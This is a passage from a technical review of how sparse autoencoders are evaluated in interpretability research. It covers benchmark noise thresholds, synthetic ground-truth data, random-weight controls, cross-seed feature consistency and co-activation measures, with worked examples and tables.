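Both of the negative probing studies found flaws in their datasets through SAE features. While preparing their data on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably also improved the linear probes that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a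 grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the suspicious labels with logistic regression, by reading the sentences where it disagreed with CoLA. They similarly found a different dataset flaw by running a probe over ordinary text and reading what activated it most. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because they split a difference between two datasets into many separately labelled parts, whereas a probe gives a single direction. Whether that advantage justifies training an SAE depends on how often it reveals something that a careful reader with a probe would have missed, which neither study measured.

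## Checking the scores themselves

Many comparisons between SAEs rest on score differences of 0.01 or 0.02, and whether a gap that small is meaningful depends on the metric. A metric should give nearly the same score when run twice on the same SAE. It should give better SAEs higher scores in cases where the right answer is known, and it should score a trained SAE well above one with random parts. Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a metric will pass the others. For example, a metric can give the same score on every run without measuring the quality of the SAE.

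David Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, applied all three checks to the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The audit covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretation and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe by cross-validation. Chanin left out the absorption rate, which diagnoses one particular fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

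### Running the same test twice

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random seed, so any spread in the scores is noise from the test.

Suppose an evaluator scores two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 (from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

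|Δ|* = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Test | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
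| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

A 0.02 difference between two SAEs' scores could easily be noise on SCR with 10 features ablated (SCR top-10), where the threshold is 0.031, but it is real on sae-probes with five features, where the threshold is 0.008.

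TPP is less reliable than SCR when few features are ablated. With 10 features ablated, the mean TPP score was 0.025 and the threshold for a reliable difference was about 0.039, so a second SAE would need more than twice the score of the first to beat it reliably. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each varied by nearly 0.02 between runs, so small differences in either score alone mean very little. Their average barely moved because a high cause score tended to come with a low isolation score.

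Repeating the test on each SAE and averaging the scores lowers the threshold. By the audit's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three runs and about 1.5s with five. The audit's own rounded figures, 1.6s and 1.0s, are lower than the formula gives. Five runs would lower the SCR top-10 threshold to about 0.012, so the gap of 0.02 would exceed it. The noise differed by up to a factor of two among the four public SAEs that Chanin tested, so these thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs.

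They also cover only noise in the evaluation. A claim that one training method beats another has to allow for variation between training runs as well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* trained a Matryoshka SAE with 524,000 features from five seeds, and its single-feature accuracy on sae-probes had a standard deviation of 0.002, twice the evaluation noise. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 0.008. A gap of 0.006 between two SAEs on this test would show that one SAE is better at it, but not that its training method is better.

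### Following the scores through training

Chanin next trained a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B at each of two sparsity levels (k = 50 and k = 100), using 1.5 billion tokens for each of the four SAEs, and ran the tests on 28 snapshots of each. Scores for sparse probing, automated interpretation and the RAVEL average rose as training went on.

With 50 or more features ablated, SCR and TPP both fell during training in all four SAEs. With 10 ablated, TPP rose in all four, but SCR still fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone using SCR at this standard setting could conclude that training was making the SAE worse.

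Such a decline could mean that the metric is bad or that training made the features worse, since the loss can reward absorption and merging. Chanin treats it as a clear sign of a bad metric, but data with known features is better evidence of which explanation is right.

The snapshots also show how well each test distinguishes between SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the variation from one snapshot to the next. The ratio was 14 for mean squared error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 1.8 for automated interpretation, and 1 or less for RAVEL's separate cause and isolation scores. At a ratio near 1, picking the better SAE from a single snapshot is roughly as reliable as guessing.

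A harder comparison used four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes training sampled at each step. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds and measured how much of each score's variance came from the variant, the seed and the snapshot. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores, a share that pure noise exceeds less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and the other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's average. The variants' rankings on different tests were also nearly unrelated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four more varied SAEs.

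These variants may be about equally good, in which case a test that can't separate them is correct. Mean squared error is steady enough to separate them, but it measures only reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction often gets close to its final level with far less data than the full 500 million tokens, while features keep becoming more reproducible. A flat reconstruction curve therefore doesn't show that the features have settled.

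### Building data with a known answer

SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, supplies the known answer. It has 16,384 underlying features, each with a random direction in 768 dimensions. Their frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. The program builds each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with weak correlations between the draws. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold that matches its frequency.
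2. Switch off every child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
3. Give each active feature a size, typically 4 to 5, and scale each child's size by how strong its parent is.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its size, and add the results and a fixed offset.

Suppose "animal" has an average size of 5 but a size of 6 on one input, where "dog" has an initial size of 4. The size of "dog" becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. "Bird" can't be active on the same input, because "animal" can have only one active child. The benchmark has 128 such trees, each with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Together they contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 aren't in any tree. On average, 34 features are active at once.

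Fitting so many directions into 768 dimensions causes superposition. The absolute cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

The benchmark has two main ground-truth scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It pairs learned features with true ones, one to one, in whatever way makes the total similarity highest, and averages the result:

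MCC = average over matched pairs of |w_j · d_i|

where w_j is a decoder direction and d_i a true direction, both of length 1. The other score, F1, compares activity. It treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the learned feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the learned feature activates. The absorbed "starts with S" feature from the toy example would contribute a perfect 1 to MCC, but with a recall of 0.8 its F1 is only about 0.89.

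### Which objectives recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the data contains, because they expect SAEs on language models to be too narrow as well. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored close to each other on both metrics. L1 SAEs did poorly on everything in a version with deeper trees, yet had the best MCC when feature sizes varied widely, which the team couldn't explain. Raising L0 increased both correct detections and false alarms.

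Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. These SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the team increased superposition, they reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well, apparently because their more flexible encoder used accidental overlaps between directions. When a more flexible encoder improves reconstruction, researchers should therefore check whether the features are better before crediting them for the improvement.

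Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest learned feature. At k = 20, this was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's last place conflicts with the original results, but TopK's lead doesn't, because those results didn't include plain TopK. Dead features may partly explain the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many in Matryoshka SAEs at low L0, and changed the auxiliary loss to revive more of them. But Matryoshka also came last at k = 100. The two teams used different training settings and different scores, so the objective alone may not explain either ranking.

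### Testing the tests on 35 synthetic SAEs

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five types at seven sparsity levels) and built artificial versions of three tests. The probing tasks are to detect whether a particular true feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. TPP uses four sibling features as its classes, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees. The audit can't cover automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model.

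The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC across the 35 SAEs. The three settings are 1, 4 and 16 features for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 ablated features for SCR and TPP.

| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations partly outside the SAE's range | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
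| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE's range | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

"Outside the SAE's range" means the 12,288 rarer features that a dictionary of 4,096 probably has no room for. TPP tracked MCC better on these features than on the ones the SAE could learn, even though it should be uninformative about them.

SCR looks reasonable at its smallest setting. But Chanin also built an oracle, an artificial SAE with 4,096 exactly correct directions and activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR top-10. This may be because SCR ablates a fixed number of features. If a single feature carries the unwanted concept, as in the oracle, ablating ten also removes nine others that the classifier may need. In a worse SAE, more of the ten might carry the unwanted concept. This guess would also fit the negative correlations at larger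 settings.

No setting of TPP passes both this check and the training check. With 10 features ablated, TPP rises during training but has no relation to MCC. With 500, it tracks MCC but falls during training. It also correlates negatively with F1 at all three settings.

Sparse probing does much better, but its scores level off near the maximum. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

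Chanin also retested SCR top-10 on three variants of the data, and its correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This range is weaker evidence than it looks because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and the oracle result alone is a good reason not to rank SAEs by SCR. This affects SAEBench's main finding, because Matryoshka came first on five of the eight tests, including SCR and TPP. Matryoshka's lead now rests on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, which still make a reasonable case for it.

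### Comparing against damaged and random SAEs

Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. The first version has a shuffled decoder, so each feature is active on the same tokens as before but adds another feature's direction. The second has random weights and a threshold that keeps L0 the same. Chanin used fewer tests here, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
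|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features ablated | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and interpretation use only the encoder, so destroying the decoder does not change their scores. An evaluator needs at least one test that also uses the decoder. SCR and TPP detect the damage, although they rank working SAEs poorly. The last column gives each test's practical floor. For example, random weights achieve a probing accuracy of 0.74.

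Korznikov and colleagues used more demanding controls, in which one part of the SAE is random and the rest trains around it:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

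The soft-frozen version came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder directions had moved little. The team suspected that SAEs get most of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

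| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | RAVEL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs, and that current scores are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

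They are right about the scores, but "match" is too strong. They compared a trained SAE with a control 30 times on each measure, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at single-feature probing in 21 and at editing in 20, even with only three seeds. In probing with five features, the soft-frozen SAE kept only 64% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which gives an accuracy of 0.5. Interpretation scores also distinguished the frozen encoder, since only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

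The tie on RAVEL is the most striking result, but it is informative only at layer 12. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. At layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the controls 0.49 to 0.51, so these SAEs made barely any successful edits. The Llama results have the same problem. Even at layer 12, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is not far above 0.5.

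The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and y the direction of an underlying feature. In 2,304 dimensions, they are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The constraint allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6y, which has a cosine of about 0.6 with y, whereas unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So each feature can learn a direction while keeping a large random component.

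Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary underlying feature lying within the allowed range of any starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a learned direction could still have a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and lowered the RAVEL score only from 0.728 to 0.681. The experiment shows that an SAE can edit facts well with very inexact directions, but not that the directions need no learning. The frozen decoder tests that more directly, and it did much worse at editing.

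The team recommends training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the controls on each metric. This takes four training runs instead of one, which is reasonable for a paper that proposes a new objective. Someone evaluating a public SAE can shuffle its decoder without any training.

A different control trains a normal SAE on a randomised language model. The frozen controls test whether a score reflects what the SAE has learned, and this one tests the same for the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this control to Pythia models of many sizes and found that both reconstruction and interpretation scores were often similar to those for trained models. A random model still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE may find readable features for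 particular words even though the model has learned nothing.

### What an average leaves out

Interpretation scores usually count every feature equally, but Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a few features can account for a large share of the activation. They measure a feature's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. If a feature's activation is 6 and all the activations add up to 20, its dominance is 0.3. Across the SAEs they evaluated, the ten most frequently active features had a median combined share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs their share was more than 30%.

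The most dominant features were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Ten features out of thousands hardly change an unweighted average, so an SAE can score well even if its most dominant features are hard to interpret. This supports Smith and colleagues' advice to also report a frequency-weighted average. In the median SAE, over 90% of the activation comes from other features, so the problem is most serious in SAEs with a few very dominant features.

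### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their benchmark carry over to language models because it reproduces patterns found there. In both, Matryoshka SAEs have good features but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor features, and linear probes beat both kinds of SAE. But researchers already knew these patterns when the benchmark appeared, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting a new result would be.

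BeFOND, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, provides a better test of whether gains on synthetic data carry over to a real model. It has no encoder. Instead, overlapping features compete over several rounds to explain each input, and the learning rule compensates for rare features being active so seldom. BeFOND beat the other SAEs tested on SynthSAEBench, including at detecting the rarest quarter of features. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 features, it scored 0.789 on single-feature probing accuracy versus 0.774 for Matryoshka, and 0.827 on RAVEL versus 0.748 for BatchTopK. Both gaps are well above Chanin's thresholds, and the team trained several seeds of each method. The probing differences were smaller with five features. The gain carried over, though only at one layer of one model, and BeFOND needs more computation.

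TopK looks like a counterexample. It recovered nearly every feature in the simplest synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, but on Gemma its frozen versions scored close to the trained one. They conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple data. But they also argue that the scores can't show that an SAE has learned the right features, so the similar scores on Gemma don't establish that TopK failed to learn them.

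The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a single direction, and its settings for hierarchy, correlation and superposition are guesses about language models. Nothing in it uses the activations to compute an output, so it can't test whether a feature affects behaviour. These limits matter less when a metric fails, because ranking a perfect SAE below 11 imperfect ones is a defect however unrealistic the data is. Sparse probing's success is less certain to carry over to language models. Its scores for features outside the SAE's range should have little relation to MCC, and on the original data the correlation was only 0.23. It rose to about 0.7 when Chanin made features more frequent or more variable in size.

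## Checking whether the same features return in a second training run

Nobody has a list of the variables a language model represents, but an evaluator can train a second SAE with a different random seed and compare its features with the first's. The seed sets the SAE's starting weights and does not affect the language model. If the first SAE found variables that the model represents, the second should find them too.

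### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match them by direction:

1. Train two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second.
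3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the encoder directions.
5. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine above 0.7 in each.

The sharing rate is the fraction of features that pass. A simpler rule skips the pairing and gives each feature its best match, even if several features choose the same one. Suppose two SAEs, A and B, have three features each, with these decoder similarities:

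| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

With best match, all three features in A pass the threshold, and their average similarity is 0.88. But A1 and A2 are both matched to B1. The best one-to-one pairing matches A2 to B2 instead, with a similarity of 0.30, so only two of the three features pass and the average falls to 0.72. Best match also gives a different result when the comparison starts from B, because only two of B's features have a match in A.

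On real SAEs, the choice between best match and the Hungarian algorithm makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same sharing rate with both, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a 98% overlap between the features that the two rules matched. Best match takes much less time and memory. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports that the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for 131,000 features.

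The threshold and the use of the encoder matter more. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder pairings disagree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best match, the fraction above 0.7 and the stricter shared fraction, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

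Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid a threshold. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing:

PW-MCC = (1/M) · max over pairings π of Σ_i |d_i · d′_π(i)|

Here d_i and d′_π(i) are paired decoder directions of length 1, and M is the width. This is the MCC of the previous section with a second learned dictionary in place of the true one. It is 0.72 in the small example. When there are more than two runs, Song and colleagues average it over all pairs of runs.

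Even two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.15, because with so many candidates, each direction has a slightly similar one in the other dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore reports every stability score against a random baseline. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance.

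### How many features come back

On a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, two of Paulo and Belrose's TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of them. (EleutherAI's earlier post gives 53% for what looks like the same experiment, so the figure may be uncertain by about ten points.) On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the rate was 30%. This drop may not be due to model size alone, since the Llama SAE was also wider, and extra width was enough to lower the rate on Pythia. Raising k also lowered the rate, and longer training raised it.

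The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were compared. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero, but nine runs is a small number to extrapolate from.

The features that activated most often usually had counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, more active features weren't consistently found in more runs, and many unshared features were active more often than features found in every run. Song and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, found that similarity rose more regularly with activation frequency in TopK SAEs on a different part of Pythia-160M. The average similarity of matched pairs was 0.51 for features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million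 tokens, 0.84 for the largest group (54 to 1,200 times) and 0.96 for the 33 most active features. Rare features seem to be the least reproducible, but a high activation rate doesn't guarantee that a feature will return.

Comparing two runs gives an overall rate of recurrence but little information about any particular feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature in one SAE reappeared in the other 95, using best match on the decoder alone. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Just over half the features reappeared in at least 95% of them ("stable"), and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% ("unstable"). A feature that returns 75% of the time has a 25% chance of being missing from a single comparison run, but only about a 0.4% chance of being missing from all four of four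 independent runs. An evaluator who cares about one feature should therefore train several more SAEs.

Comparing public SAEs to see whether features return can be misleading. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so two of them may have similar features partly because they began with the same weights.

### The case for reporting consistency

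Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Labelling features takes work, and nobody can reuse the labels if the next run produces different features. Steering and ablation results also become hard to replicate. The 2026 version of the paper makes an exception for one-off applied work, where longer training may be a better use of resources than a second run.

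Song and colleagues also think the pessimism about consistency is excessive. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This score isn't comparable to a sharing rate of 42% or 30%. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, PW-MCC would be 0.80 even though 30% of the features had no good match. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave each type of SAE its highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 shows what tuning can achieve rather than how a typical SAE performs.

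The cosine similarity between paired features reflects how close they are in meaning. When a language model rated how similar the paired features' descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs with the lowest cosine similarity averaged 1.7.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. If two TopK SAEs satisfy the spark condition (so that sparse combinations are unique) and perfectly reconstruct enough varied inputs, their dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of the features. The theorem's sufficient set has k·C(M, k)² inputs, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. For 16 features with three active, this is 940,800 inputs, and for a real SAE it is vastly larger. Song and colleagues accept that a high PW-MCC on a language model is evidence of consistency, not proof that the solution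 is unique.

Studies disagree about whether TopK or L1 SAEs are more consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found TopK well ahead, but Paulo and Belrose found L1 more consistent, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, at an L0 of about 60, 0.3% of L1 features were unstable, compared with 10% for TopK, although the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). Rarely active features may account for the conflict. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many, which lowered the average, while Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. An average over all features can also hide how consistent the most important ones are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by importance as well as matching them across seeds.

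### Similar scores from different features

An SAE can reach nearly the same benchmark scores as another without learning the same features. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 25 million tokens were on average only 0.002 below the reference on loss recovered and 0.007 below it on RAVEL. The features were much further from agreement:

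| SAE | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Shared, with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that agreement on a partner isn't enough to count two features as the same. In one matched pair of ReLU features with moderate similarity, the 5-million-token feature responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

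Even the agreement on partners may be partly an artefact. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely in dictionaries this large unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some pairs may match because neither feature moved far from their shared starting direction, and SAEs with different seeds would agree less.

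It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the smaller budget without comparing two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens with different seeds. If those shared only 30–40% of their features, as Paulo and Belrose's did, 29% at 50 million tokens would be close to the most anyone could expect. The experiment shows that more data makes features more reproducible, but it doesn't show how much data is enough.

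### When the subspace returns but the features don't

When a feature doesn't return in a second run, the second SAE may still represent the same information with different features. Suppose one SAE has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No feature in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so the sharing rate is zero. But each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, so both span the same three-dimensional space.

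Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern among their unstable features. They trained a classifier on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to another. It worked about as well there, with an F1 of around 0.7, so the unstable features of different runs lie in similar regions. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well.

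The region is still large, though. The unstable features had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. Two regions this large would overlap considerably by chance, so the classifier is better evidence than the overlap.

Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how the pattern could arise. They built 100 underlying features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered the plane itself better than chance. The spark condition explains why the features in the plane are hard to recover. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many different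 combinations of them produce the same activation.

### Artefacts, or samples from a larger set?

The simplest explanation is that unstable features are artefacts of training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did little damage. Removing stable features affected reconstruction and next-token loss much more, even though the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features largely disappeared on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretation fails to do.

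The other explanation is that more valid features exist than one dictionary can hold, and each run learns a different selection. Paulo and Belrose found unshared features with good descriptions. One represented abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with 87% accuracy (chance was 50%). The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. They picked this example for its contrast, and unshared features scored lower on average, but many still scored well.

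Song and colleagues show that SAEs can recover the underlying features well even when consistency between runs is low. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 underlying ones. The learned features matched the true ones closely, with a ground-truth MCC of 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Several candidates matched each underlying feature well, and different runs learned different ones. A low PW-MCC is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has missed the underlying features.

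If each training run samples its unstable features from a set of candidates, that set would have to be very large. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 1,600 features in each dictionary were unstable. If each candidate had at most a 5% chance of appearing in a given run, there would have to be at least 32,000 candidates, twice the width of the dictionary. There could plausibly be that many word fragments and rare names, but it is less plausible that all the candidates are distinct variables that the model uses.

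Calling the unstable features artefacts also seems too strong. Longer training reduced their share, but it was still about 8% at 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that recurred most across runs and trained it briefly, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE, but some features drifted towards less reproducible directions. This suggests that those directions help reconstruction. Ablating unstable features has a small effect when averaged over all text, but a rare feature could still matter on the few inputs where it is active.

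The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations. Some unshared features are probably real but rare, and others are arbitrary ways of dividing a region that the model does use. In the second case, an evaluator can reasonably make claims about the region but not about the individual feature. Failure to recur is a reason to test a feature further before relying on it, for example by checking its description on new text or ablating it where it is active.

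A feature can recur across training runs and still be flawed. If the loss favours absorption, every run may learn a "starts with S" feature that fails to fire on the same S words.

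## Mapping how features are organised

If two training runs can divide the same region of activation space among different features, an evaluator may learn more from groups of features than from single ones. The evaluator can group features by comparing their decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity, or by comparing the inputs on which they are active. The two methods often give different groups.

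### Two maps that can disagree

Suppose an evaluator runs an SAE with these three features on ten tokens:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Active on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 2 |
| Tuesday | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 3, 4 |
| Calendar date | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A map of feature directions doesn't show which features fire together. The "Monday" and "Tuesday" features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the map puts them close together, but they never fire on the same token. "Monday" never fires without "calendar date", even though their directions are perpendicular.

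Counting shared tokens isn't enough for the second map, because a feature that fires almost everywhere shares tokens with everything. A fourth feature that fires on nine of the ten tokens, including both Mondays, would share two tokens with "Monday", exactly as many as "calendar date" does. Two common measures correct for this:

Jaccard = n₁₁ / (n_i + n_j − n₁₁)

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n_i(N − n_i) · n_j(N − n_j))

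Here features i and j fire on n_i and n_j of the N tokens. Both fire on n₁₁ tokens, neither on n₀₀, only i on n₁₀, and only j on n₀₁. For "Monday" and "calendar date", Jaccard is 0.40 and φ is 0.50. For "Monday" and the frequent feature, they fall to 0.22 and 0.17. For "Monday" and "Tuesday", Jaccard is 0 and φ is −0.25. Jaccard can't go below zero, so it can't measure negative correlation.

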